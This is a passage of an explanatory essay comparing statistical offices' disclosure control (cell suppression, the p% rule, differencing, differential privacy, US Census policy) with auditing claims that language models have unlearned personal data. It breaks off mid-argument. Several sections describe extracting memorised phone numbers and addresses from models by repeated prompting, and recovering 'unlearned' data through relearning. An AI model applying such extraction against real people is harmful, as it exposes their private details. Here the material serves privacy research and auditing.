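# Hiding a value or removing a record: what audits of personal-data unlearning in language models should test

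## Personal data in published statistics and in language models

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical offices use to publish figures without revealing confidential facts about individual people or firms. In the younger field of machine unlearning, researchers look for ways to make a trained AI model forget part of what it learned, often facts about a particular person. In both fields, an organisation condenses data about many people into something outsiders can use, such as a table or a chatbot, and must avoid revealing one person's details. It can hide the details in a product that still depends on them, or it can remake the product as if the person had never been in the data. An outsider who looks for the details and fails to find them cannot tell, from that alone, which the organisation did.

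### How a table gives away the people in it

A statistical office builds a table from records. A record is the data that one person, household or firm contributes, such as a census form or a company's return to a business survey. Each item in a record, such as a turnover figure or a phone number, is a value. The office sorts the records into groups, by region or industry or sex, and publishes one number for each group in a cell of the table. A cell in a table of counts gives the number of records in the group, and a cell in a table of sums gives the total of some quantity across them. The release is whatever outsiders receive, which is the finished table or, for a language model, the model that a company puts into public use.

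Adding people together looks like protection enough, and for large groups it usually is. The trouble comes with small ones, as Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, show with a series of small invented examples. Their chapter on tables of sums, *Magnitude tabular data*, has one that gives the turnover of firms by region and industry, with the number of firms in brackets:

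| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 540 (12) | 231 (15) |
| Region 2 | 48 (2) | 125 (8) |

If only one firm contributed to the 48, the cell would be that firm's turnover, and any competitor who knew that the region had only one such firm would learn the figure. If two firms contributed, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's, so a firm that reported 30 would know that the other reported 18. With three firms, subtraction gives only the sum of the other two, which is why offices commonly require at least three contributors to a cell. A cell with many contributors can still reveal a firm's turnover if that firm dominates the total. In another of the handbook's examples, a region has 51 mining companies and one of them accounts for 99% of the turnover, so the published total is a close estimate of that company's figure.

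Tables of counts can also reveal personal data, even though a count contains no figure about anybody. The chapter *Frequency tables* gives an invented example in which 70 people in one area are sorted by sex and marital status, and exactly one is a single woman. A neighbour who recognises her learns little from this table, but a second table splits the same 70 people by hours worked, and its only non-zero entry for single women is a 1 under "15 or less". The neighbour now knows her working hours. A count of 2 lets each of the two people learn about the other, as with the two firms. Real tables carry the same risk. In the 2001 census of the United Kingdom, one area had 184 residents and only one man aged 85 or over. Without protection, a table of health by age and sex for that area would have revealed to his neighbours that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

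Statisticians usually protect sums by leaving the risky cell blank, which they call cell suppression. Blanking the 48 hides the value but leaves the two firms in the statistics, because their turnover is still part of the total for Region 2 and of every national figure the office builds from it. A reader with enough of those totals may be able to work out the missing value.

### How a language model comes to hold a phone number

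A language model is a program that continues text. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model for policymakers as a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. During training, software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The model stores whatever it keeps from its training text in these weights.

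*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a guide written for the expert pool of the European Union's data protection board, describes how a language model is trained and how it generates text. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model receives a stretch of tokens, with the ones that follow hidden, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, expresses the error as a number, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the trained model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

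Suppose the training text includes a few hundred emails from the same person, each ending with her name and phone number. Each pass over that signature makes the model slightly more likely to produce those digits after her name, and eventually it may complete the name with the number. Researchers call this memorisation, though the word can mislead. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that the model contains no literal copy of the text. The number is "in" the model only in the sense that the model will produce it when given suitable opening words.

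The standard way to test whether a language model reproduces its training text is to give it the start of a text and see whether it continues with the rest. The result depends on how the software picks each token. Hayes and colleagues gave 50 tokens of a training text to Pythia 12B, an openly available model, and looked for the next 50. When the software always took the most probable token, it reproduced the first 36 correctly but got the 37th wrong, because the true token was only the second most probable. When it drew at random from the 40 most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so ten attempts at 16.2% have about an 83% chance of producing the passage. A model that fails to reproduce a text on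 one attempt can therefore still reproduce it when prompted repeatedly. Luck does not explain such matches, because on emails that a smaller Pythia model had never seen, the same procedure almost never produced the true continuation, even with very many attempts.

Language models have been known to reproduce personal data from their training data since at least 2020. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address by only sending it queries. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 315,000 outputs from seven models whose training data included the emails of the energy company Enron, and checked every phone number in the outputs against the training data. Of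 the 27,262 real phone numbers in the training data, 1,091 appeared in the outputs at least once. The models reproduced 8 of the 564 numbers that occurred once in the training data (1.4%), but 375 of the 1,425 that occurred 46 times or more (26.3%), as happens when every reply in a thread quotes the same signature. The attack needed little skill. When prompted with an email header with every field left empty, the largest model produced an average of 374 real email addresses per 5,000 prompts.

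However, most of what looked like personal data in these outputs was invented. In an average run, one model given prompts that invited contact details wrote 939 different strings formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 were real. An auditor who counts all such strings will therefore overstate the leak many times over. All seven models are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages do not apply to commercial chatbots. The effect of repetition probably does, since Hayes and colleagues also found it when they tested phone numbers.

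### Unlearning, and what an auditor can say about it

Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that points to a particular person, such as a phone number, a home address, a birth date, an identity number or a name linked to an address. People sometimes want a company to delete their PII, and European Union law gives them a right to erasure. A company can find and delete a row in a database, but a language model doesn't store its training data in rows. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can pick out and delete one training example from a model's weights, because the weights can't be read that way.

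*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the problem its name and set the goal that a system should run "as if the data had never existed". Work on removing single examples from one type of model, under the name "decremental learning", is older. The obvious method is to delete the record from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is slow. Cao and Yang found a faster method for models that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. Their system stores the sums, and to forget a record it subtracts the record's share from each sum and recomputes the model. For a detector of malicious web code, retraining took more than a day and the subtraction took less than a second.

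A statistical office could remove a firm from a table of totals by subtracting the firm's share. This does not work for a language model. Each adjustment of the weights starts from weights that all the earlier text has shaped, so there is no separate share to subtract.

Researchers on language models have kept this goal and added terms for it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the records to be deleted, and a retain set, which holds all the others. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the aim as a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone, or at least one that behaves like it. Even dividing the data is difficult when a request concerns a single address, because the address may occur in a directory, a court filing and an old forum post. Xu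 and colleagues warn that a forget set assembled for convenience can miss some of the texts from which the model learned the fact.

The word "unlearning" also became less precise with the arrival of chatbots. Bogen and colleagues observe that it now covers two goals, removing the effect of training data from the model and keeping certain content out of the model's outputs, and that these need different methods. It is therefore safest to use "unlearning" for any procedure that someone says makes a trained model forget, whatever the procedure achieves. An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether the developer's claims about the model are true. Liu points out that what counts as an audit depends on how unlearning is defined. Auditing is easy if unlearning only requires the model to do badly on a specified list of inputs.

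Suppose a chatbot gives a woman's home address to anyone who types in her name, and she asks the company to delete it. A month later the chatbot replies that it does not know where she lives, and the company announces that it has unlearned her data. An auditor then has to say what the new reply shows.

There are several possible reasons why the model does not state her address. The company may have added a filter that removes the address before the user sees it. It may have trained the model further to refuse politely, so that the usual question no longer works but an unusual one still does. Or it may have trained a new model without any text about her. A user cannot tell these apart in the chat window. The missing address is also weak evidence of deletion because models normally do not state the personal data they trained on. In the Enron experiment, about 96% of the real phone numbers in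 the training data never appeared in any of the 315,000 outputs, although nobody had deleted anything. Those prompts did not ask about particular people, and pointed questions would have drawn out more numbers.

Auditors can run three kinds of test. An output test checks whether the model states the value when asked. A recovery test checks whether the auditor can get the value back by any available means, including reading the model's internal signals. Another such means, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as relearning, is to train the model briefly on a small part of the deleted data and see whether the rest returns. An influence test compares the model with a reference model, trained by the same procedure on the retain set alone, to find differences that result from the forget set.

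*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, grades unlearning on a scale that roughly parallels these tests. At the lowest level, the model does not reveal the forget set under ordinary prompts. At a higher level, the traces inside the model are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. At the highest level, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Most methods that work by further training reach only the lowest level, and reaching the highest remains an open problem for large models.

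How thoroughly the company must remove the woman's data depends on why she made the request. If she fears that a stranger will come to her door, she needs to know that nobody can get her address out of the model, and output and recovery tests help show that. If she objects to the company using her data at all, removing the address is not enough, and only an influence test comes close to checking whether her objection has been met.

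## How statistical offices hide a value, and how they check it

Cell suppression has two stages. In primary suppression, the office blanks every cell that would reveal too much about one contributor. In secondary suppression, it blanks other cells so that nobody can calculate the sensitive ones from the remaining figures. Most of the mathematics concerns the second stage, but the first is also complicated, because how much a cell reveals depends on who might be reading the table.

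### Which cells reveal too much

A sensitive cell is one the office considers unsafe to publish. The minimum frequency rule usually requires a cell to have at least three contributors, though some offices set the number higher. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a guide for the United Kingdom's Higher Education Statistics Agency, mentions government thresholds of 5, 10 and 20. A higher threshold makes it harder to isolate someone by comparing overlapping tables, but the guide finds no statistical justification for any particular number above three.

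Counting contributors does not help when one of them dominates the cell, like the mining company with 99% of its region's turnover. For sums of business data, offices therefore also look at the size of the contributions. Under the (n, k) dominance rule, a cell is sensitive if its n largest contributions make up more than k% of its total. With n = 1 and k = 90, a cell is sensitive when a single firm accounts for more than 90% of the total.

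*Magnitude tabular data* gives an example in which this rule fails. A cell's total is 100,000, and the two largest firms contributed 50,000 and 49,000. The largest firm has only half of the total, so the office would publish the cell. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest firm contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

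The p% rule deals with this case. It makes a cell sensitive if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

The left side is the smaller firms' combined contribution. It is also the error in the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest firm's figure, because that estimate is X − x₂. The office chooses p, the smallest percentage error it will accept. With p = 10, the smaller firms in the example would have to contribute at least 5,000, which is 10% of 50,000. They contributed only 1,000, so the office blanks the cell. The rule considers only the second-largest firm because no other single contributor can estimate anyone's figure more closely.

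A dominance rule for the two largest firms would also catch this cell, but it blanks some cells needlessly. Suppose the total is 110,000 and the two largest firms contributed 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm can subtract its own contribution from the total and estimate its rival's at 60,000. That is 15.4% too high, so the cell passes the p% rule with p = 10. The corresponding dominance rule, with k = 90.9, classes the cell as sensitive because the two firms' combined 102,000 is more than 90.9% of the total, or about 100,000. *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p% rule for this reason.

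These rules all depend on a guess about what an attacker knows. Several competitors who pool their figures, or a financial adviser who works for all of them, could subtract their combined turnover from the total to learn what the remaining firms earned. The office usually has no way of knowing whether anyone can do this. In a cell with 100 firms, 99 might be on the stock market and have to publish their figures, so anyone could work out the last one's. An office that guarded every cell against this would have to blank every cell with 100 firms or fewer, so it guards only against the attackers it considers realistic.

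In foreign trade statistics, the usual rules would blank a very large part of the detailed tables, so offices protect a firm only if it has asked for protection, and only in cells where it is the largest contributor and has more than a certain share.

### Why one blank is not enough

Suppose a table gives the production of an economic sector in millions of euros. The total is 56,600. Two of the three subsectors show 47,600 and 8,002, and the office has blanked the third. Any reader can recover the blanked figure by subtraction, since 56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998.

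The office usually blanks another subsector's figure rather than the total, so that readers still have the figure for the whole sector. If it blanks the 8,002, a reader knows only that the two missing figures add up to 9,000.

Extra blanks in the wrong places achieve nothing. Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, give an invented table of mining companies in which five of the nine cells are blank:

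| | Hard coal | Uranium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 49 | – | 50 |
| East and Midlands | – | – | – |
| Total | 98 | – | 100 |

A reader can work out all five missing values by subtraction. There are 100 − 98 = 2 uranium companies, of which 50 − 49 = 1 is in the Southern region. East and Midlands has 100 − 50 = 50 companies. Of these, 98 − 49 = 49 mine coal, so the remaining one mines uranium.

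Even when a reader cannot find the exact value of a blank cell, the totals limit what it can be. *Magnitude tabular data* works through a small table in which no cell can be negative. The letters stand for the blank cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | b | 7 |
| Row 2 | c | d | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The first column gives a + c = 6, so a is at most 6. The second row gives c + d = 3, so c is at most 3 and a is at least 3. Given everything else in the table, a could be anything from 3 to 6, and this range is called its feasibility interval.

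For large tables, offices compute these intervals by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value a quantity can take under a set of equations and limits. The office enters each blank cell as an unknown and each total as an equation, and adds the limit that no cell is negative. For each sensitive cell, the software then finds the lowest and highest values that fit these constraints.

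The p% rule also determines how wide the interval must be. In the cell of 100,000 with p = 10, suppose the interval extends to 100,000 + U. The second firm can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival has at most 51,000 + U. The rule requires this bound to be at least 10% above the rival's true 50,000, so U must be at least 4,000. In general, U must be at least (p/100) · x₁ − (X − x₁ − x₂). Offices often require the same margin below the true value.

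Many sets of extra blanks may give the required width, and the office wants the set that loses the least information. *Producing Safe Tables*, a chapter in the manual for the program τ-Argus, explains how an office can give each cell a weight, such as its value or its number of contributors, and have the program look for a set with a low total weight. Finding the best set for a large table is slow, so the program offers shortcuts, some of which blank more cells than others. *Magnitude tabular data* reports a test on an artificial table of 148,140 cells in which one method chose 16.0% of the cells as secondary suppressions and another chose 10.6%.

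Since readers can compute the intervals anyway, an office could print them in place of the blanks. Researchers have proposed this, but *Magnitude tabular data* notes that offices have not adopted it, partly because they believe most users prefer actual figures.

### What the office's check covers

An office that follows these steps confirms that the sensitive cell is blank and works out how closely a reader could estimate its value from the rest of the table. It treats the cell as safe only if that estimate is imprecise enough. According to the US Census Bureau's web page *Disclosure*, computer programs and analysts check tables before release for sensitive cells and for blanks that readers could closely estimate by subtraction. In the terms used for language models, the office runs a recovery test on its own release, whereas an output test would only check for the blank.

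The check still has gaps. A stranger can compute only the interval from 3 to 6, but a contributor may be able to do better. If b is a single firm's figure, that firm can compute a exactly, as 7 − b. Offices therefore reject any pattern in which a row's only two blanks are the figures of two different single firms. They must also make sure that a cell they have blanked in one table does not appear in another.

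Nested tables are harder to protect. Official statistics place towns within counties and bakeries within food production, and a reader who uses the equations from every level at once will usually get much narrower intervals than one who takes each level separately. The minimum standards in *Magnitude tabular data* require protection only against the second kind of reader. The handbook considers this reader more realistic, and a complete check would take too much computing time or leave too many blanks. An office can therefore approve a table whose protection a more determined reader could partly undo.

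No office can check a new table against everything it has published or will publish. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* describes how the number of comparisons grows. Checking a new table against each of N earlier tables takes N comparisons. If a reader might combine the new table with two earlier ones, the number grows with N², and with three it grows with N³. Tables the office has not yet made could also expose a figure in this one.

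### What a blank gives away

Withholding a figure reveals something about it. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* gives an example in which a row of student numbers has a total of 21, visible counts of 13 and 4, and two blanks. The blanks must add up to 4, which allows several combinations. But the guide lists "<3" among the marks that an office can put in a blank cell. If both cells carried that mark, each count would have to be 2.

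For a similar reason, *Magnitude tabular data* says that offices must keep the value of p secret. From the cell of 110,000, the second firm could work out only that its rival had at most 60,000. If it also knew that the office used p = 10, it could reason that the office would publish the cell only if 60,000 was at least 10% above the rival's figure. That figure could then be at most 60,000 / 1.1, or about 54,500. The true figure is 52,000, so knowing p would reduce the error in the second firm's estimate from 15.4% to about 5%.

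The problem is worse when a computer system answers questions about confidential data one at a time and refuses those that would expose someone. Let a, b and c be the secret figures of three people. A user asks for the largest of the three, and the system answers 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 9, the system can answer safely, because the user cannot tell which of the two it belongs to and learns nothing new about c. If it is less than 9, answering would reveal that c is 9, so the system refuses. But a user who knows this policy can infer from the refusal that c is 9.

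A refusal can also expose several people at once. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with figures between 0 and 100, where the system refuses any answer that would reveal a figure to within 1. If the system refuses to give the sum of the first two figures, that sum must be so low or so high that both figures lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third figures, and the system answers 50. The second figure therefore cannot be near 100, so the first two are both at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

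The slides present a solution from *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, in which the system decides whether to refuse without looking at the data. It considers only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. It refuses if the answer would expose someone under any set of figures that fits what the user already knows. In the example with a, b and c, it would refuse the second question whether or not c was 9. The user could have predicted the refusal, and so learns nothing from it. However, the system also refuses questions that it could have answered safely. A chatbot that refuses questions about one person and nobody else may also reveal something by refusing.

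### Filling in the blanks in US employment data

The handbook's standards assume that few readers would go to the trouble of using every equation in a nested table. The economists Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) used them all in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, a study of the Bureau's annual data on jobs by county and industry. They put the share of missing county-industry cells at 55 to 70%, depending on the year. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), who had tried earlier to fill in the gaps, reported that two out of three employment figures were missing. For each missing figure, the Bureau gave a range, such as 0 to 19 jobs or 20 to 99.

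Eckert and colleagues wanted complete data for economic research, not information about individual firms. For each year from 1975 to 2016, they combined the county, state and national files. The county figures for bakery jobs must add up to the state figure, and the state figures must add up to the national one. Within a county, jobs at bakeries and other food producers must add up to the total for food manufacturing. Together with the Bureau's ranges, these conditions form a linear program with 5 to 7 million cells. Many sets of figures can satisfy the conditions, so the program selects one that keeps the cells as close as possible to the midpoints of their ranges. It produced a figure for every blank, taking about 20 minutes per year of data on a Yale University computing cluster.

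One of their examples can be worked out by hand. In 2010, Autauga County in Alabama had 33 jobs in agriculture and forestry, of which 27 were in forestry and logging. The rest were in support services for farming and forestry, for which the Bureau published only the range 0 to 19. Subtraction gives 6. This is not quite certain, because since 2007 the Bureau had been slightly altering each firm's data before adding it up, a method it calls noise infusion. The 33 and the 27 could each be off by up to 2%, so the true number was 5, 6 or 7, still a far narrower range than the published one.

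The economists stress that their estimates fit the published data but may not be the true values. The program puts each figure at the midpoint of the Bureau's range unless the totals require a different value. Most of the estimates lie at that midpoint, so many of them are little more than guesses. The published data also contained errors. In 14 of the 40 years, no set of figures could satisfy all the conditions until the team loosened some of the Bureau's limits, typically by about 10 jobs. To check how well the Bureau protected a particular cell, an auditor would use the same equations to compute the cell's lowest and highest possible values, as in the 3-to-6 example.

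The Bureau has since made this kind of reconstruction harder. From the 2017 data onward, it leaves out any cell with fewer than three establishments, without marking the gap. A reader can no longer tell whether the Bureau has withheld a figure or the county has no such business, and Eckert and colleagues could not apply their method directly to the new files.

Hiding values in such detailed tables removes a lot of information. In the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a dataset from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, over 60% of more than 3.6 million cells are blank. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) argues that even this much suppression protects only against "linear attackers", who only add and subtract published figures and multiply them by constants. An attacker who also used statistical patterns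 or outside knowledge might get closer to a hidden value than the feasibility interval suggests.

### The hidden record is still in the totals

None of these checks tests whether the office has stopped using the record, and the office normally still uses it. For example, in US Economic Census tables, a D marks a cell that the Census Bureau has withheld to protect a company. According to the Bureau's *Economic Census Data Dictionary*, the withheld "data are included in higher level totals".

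This is also why offices need secondary suppression. A reader can recover the 998 only because the sector's total includes it. If the office had added up just the two visible subsectors, the total would be 55,602, and subtraction would reveal nothing. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* reports that researchers who make their own tables are advised to total only the visible cells, because this is easy and they are less likely to make mistakes. Statistical offices usually hide the cell but keep the record in every total, because another table might still include the full total of 56,600, and the two totals would again differ by 998.

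## What it means to remove a record's influence

Suppose that a single firm makes up the blanked 998, and that the office now wants a table as if this firm had never answered the survey. It deletes the firm's record and builds the table again by the same rules:

| | Subsector 1 | Subsector 2 | Subsector 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the firm | 47,600 | – | – | 56,600 |
| Without the firm | 47,600 | 8,002 | 0 | 55,602 |

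A record's influence is the difference between the release the office made and the release it would have made without the record. The firm's influence on the total is 998. The firm also affected the entry for the second subsector, although it contributed nothing to that subsector. The office blanked the 8,002 there only to stop readers from working out the 998, and would have printed the 8,002 if the firm had not been in the data.

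The office publishes only one of the two rows, and the other is hypothetical, so an outside reader cannot measure a record's influence by studying the published table.

An office can also use a record that turns out to have no influence. If it rounds the total to the nearest 10,000, it publishes 60,000 with or without the firm. But this depends on how much the other firms produced. If the others had produced 54,500 in total, including the firm's 998 would have raised the published figure from 50,000 to 60,000.

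### Subtracting one release from another

A reader who has only the second table learns nothing about the firm from it. But anyone who kept the first table can subtract 55,602 from 56,600 to get the firm's exact figure, so deleting the record has exposed the value that the blanks had hidden.

Differencing means learning about a record by subtracting one release from another. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* calls it the biggest problem in disclosure control and adds that "it has no solution". The definition of influence covers differencing if the release includes everything outsiders have received. In the example, the two tables give totals of 56,600 and 55,602. If the firm had never answered, both totals would be 55,602. The firm therefore has no influence on the second table but an influence of 998 on the pair.

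Differencing works on any two tables that cover almost the same people, even if no record was deleted. For example, one table might count the people in a town and the other the people in the map squares that roughly cover it. The tables can also come from different times. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines describes an attack that reconstructs individual records from two successive releases and compares them to find people who reported a different gender the second time.

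European offices took differencing into account when they chose methods for the 2021 census. One of the two they recommended is the cell key method, described in *Guidelines for Statistical Disclosure Control Methods for Census and Demographics Data* (Schulte Nordholt, Tent and colleagues, 2024). The office gives every person's record a random number. For each cell of a table, it combines the numbers of the people in the cell into a key, which determines how much to add to or subtract from the true count. Two cells with the same people always get the same change, so nobody can average the changes away by asking for the same count many times. If two cells differ by one person, their keys differ and their changes may too, so subtracting the published counts may give 3 or −1 where the true difference is 1. Of 30 countries that answered a survey, 18 used the method or planned to.

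### A standard that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a formal standard for disclosure control, under which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from published statistics that they could not have learned without the statistics. Most people who fill in a census form would probably want this.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that a statistical office cannot publish anything useful and also guarantee that nobody will learn more about a person from it. In her example, a woman's height is secret. An acquaintance knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know that average. Then a statistical office publishes women's average heights by nationality. If the Lithuanian figure is 5 feet 6 inches, the acquaintance now knows that she is 5 feet 4. This is true even if she isn't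 Lithuanian and the office never measured her.

The example seems contrived because the acquaintance happens to know the one fact that fits the table, but the general proof relies on the same kind of fact. For any informative release, some piece of outside knowledge reveals little on its own but reveals a secret when combined with the release. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) disagree with Dwork about much else, but in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* they accept that, for some outside knowledge, the risk after the release exceeds any limit an office might set.

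*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives a more realistic medical example, taken from later work by Dwork and a co-author. A large American study that ran from the 1950s to the 1970s established that smoking causes cancer, and insurers may have charged smokers more as a result. A smoker who never took part would then have paid more because of the published finding. Under Dalenius's standard, the study violated this smoker's privacy, and the only remedy would have been not to publish the finding.

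Dwork therefore replaced Dalenius's comparison of what people can learn with and without the release. She compared what they can learn from the release with what they could learn from the same release made without one person's record. For the smoker outside the study, the two are identical, so the study did no harm of the kind that disclosure control is meant to prevent. For a smoker who took part, the comparison separates the effect of that smoker's own data on the insurer's estimate from the effect of the general link between smoking and cancer.

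Jarmin and colleagues defend this baseline on the grounds that anyone can protect themselves by refusing to answer a survey or returning an empty form. People who consider that enough protection cannot ask to be safer than it would make them. The argument is weaker where people cannot refuse, as when an office takes its data from tax files, and it does not help the smoker whose premium goes up.

### Differential privacy, worked on the total

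Differential privacy turns Dwork's comparison into a condition on the procedure that produces a release. The procedure must involve chance, so that the same records can lead to different published figures. Let M be the procedure, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ by one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

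The office chooses the number ε (epsilon), which must be zero or more. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. The condition must hold for every record the dataset could contain, including records that nobody has submitted.

To apply this to the sector's total, the office needs a limit on what one firm can add. Suppose everyone knows that no firm can produce more than 1,000. The office adds to the total a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability density at a distance x from zero is proportional to e^(−x/b). The scale b must be the largest possible contribution divided by ε, which is 1,000 / 1 = 1,000.

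The distances from any figure the office might publish to 56,600 and to 55,602 differ by at most 998. The probability density with the firm in the data is therefore at most e^0.998, or 2.713, times the density without it, just under the limit of 2.718. For example, the office publishes a figure above 56,600 with probability 50% if the firm is in the data and 18.4% if it is not.

An attacker who knew every other firm's production could draw only a weak conclusion from this. Suppose the attacker thinks the firm is as likely to have taken part as not, and that it produced 998 if it did. After seeing a published total of 57,000, the attacker should put the probability that the firm took part at 73%, and no other total would justify a higher probability.

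The noise also weakens differencing. Suppose the office publishes one noisy total that includes the firm and another, with fresh noise, after deleting it. The difference is 998 on average, but its standard deviation is 2,000, so it reveals almost nothing about the firm. However, a reader who collected 100 such pairs and averaged the differences would reduce the standard deviation to 200. The formula accounts for this by adding the values of ε across releases. Ten releases at ε = 1 together have an ε of 10, which raises the limiting factor to about 22,000, too large to provide much of a limit.

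Rounding fails the test even though it can hide small differences. In the variant where the other firms produced 54,500, the office always publishes 60,000 if the firm is in the data and never does if it is not, so no finite factor can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

Differential privacy limits each record's influence but does not reduce it to zero. With ε = 0, the factor would be 1, and deleting a firm could not change the probability of any release. Deleting the remaining firms one by one could not change it either. The office could therefore have produced its figures from an empty file, and they would contain no information about the firms.

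The office can remove one firm's influence completely by leaving the firm out and adding up the rest. The total of 55,602 then does not depend on that firm's record, though the other firms have as much influence as before. The office can also promise every firm in advance that its record will have only a little influence. But a small ε does not show that the office granted a firm's removal request, since the firm's record may still be in the data.

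The noise changes the total by less than 693, or about 1.2%, half of the time, but by more than about 3,000 one time in twenty. The office must add far more noise where one firm dominates. To protect the mining company with 99% of its region's turnover, it would need noise about as large as the total itself. It could instead count only part of each large firm's turnover, a technique called contribution bounding, but the total would then be far too low.

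### The US census takes up noise and gives it up

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after attacking its own published tables from 2010. Hotz and colleagues recount that the Bureau reconstructed individual records from those tables and matched them with commercial databases. It could correctly identify between 52 million and 179 million of almost 309 million people. The number depends heavily on what data an attacker already has.

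The guarantee for 2020 limited a resident's influence on most of the tables, but not on the state's total population. The Bureau published that total without noise, so adding or removing one resident changed it by exactly one. Hotz and colleagues warn that fixing exact totals can break the guarantee. Jarmin and colleagues answer that it changes the comparison, which should now be with a world in which a resident gives the correct state but may change every other answer.

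In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, ended the practice. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids noise in any new statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must first try coarsening (publishing less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages into ranges) and may suppress values only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. It also classifies swapping records between areas and using synthetic data as noise. The Bureau plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to complete the change in its largest annual survey by 2029.

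In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either far less useful or unsafe. He notes that the Bureau chose differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it kept the most useful detail. His forecast may be too bleak for tables about large groups, where coarse figures reveal little about anyone, but the Bureau itself expects to publish less for small areas. Regardless of accuracy, coarsening and suppression come with no stated limit on how much one record can change a release.

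### Hidden or visible, in or out

Whether outsiders can find a value and whether the office used the record are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Record in | Record out |
|---|---|---|
| **Value hidden** | US economic indicators in which the Census Bureau blanks sensitive cells | Researchers' tables that blank a cell and total only the visible ones |
| **Value visible** | Original US census records, open to the public after 72 years | The risk of cancer of a smoker who was not in the study |

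The top left is ordinary cell suppression. The Census Bureau says it uses suppression to protect most of its economic indicators, so the ban on noise does not affect them. One of the exceptions, the Quarterly Financial Report, will go back to suppression.

The researchers' tables at the top right are an imperfect example. Their totals leave the record out, but readers can still tell from the blank cell that there was something to hide. If the record had never existed, the cell might have shown a zero, so a trace of it remains in the layout.

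The census records at the bottom left, which Hotz and colleagues mention in a footnote, involve no failure of protection. The government releases them because it considers the risk minimal after so long. The smoker at the bottom right is the hardest case to accept, because there is no record to delete and the insurer can estimate the risk anyway. But the insurer gets an estimate for smokers in general, not a recorded fact about this smoker.

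Manuals of disclosure control sort their methods differently. Schulte Nordholt and colleagues sort them by whether a method alters the data and whether the statistical office applies it before or after adding up the records. They describe cell suppression as reducing detail "without changing the data", which implies that the record stays in, but they do not treat this as a limit on the protection. The office would have to remove a record before adding up the rest, but their main example of a method used at that stage, targeted record swapping, exchanges households between regions without removing any.

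*Statistical disclosure control for HESA* comes closer to distinguishing between hiding a value and removing a record. When readers could work out a blanked value, the guide offers two remedies. Totalling only the visible cells takes the hidden record out of the total, while blanking more cells leaves it in. But the guide bases the choice on practical grounds and does not suggest that the two remedies protect people against different things.

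Desfontaines lists one method that drops records, called sampling. The office removes some records at random before it computes anything, so that outsiders cannot be sure who is in the data. People cannot choose whether their own records are removed. The sharp distinction between hiding a value and removing a record's influence comes from Dwork's comparison, and it applies to the older methods only in hindsight.

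### Which risk should count

Some statisticians and economists think that Dwork's comparison measures the wrong thing. Hotz and colleagues want offices to judge a release by its absolute risk, the probability that an intruder who has seen it can pick out a person and state the confidential value correctly. They break this probability into two factors:

risk after the release = risk before the release × Pr(release, if the guess is right) / Pr(release)

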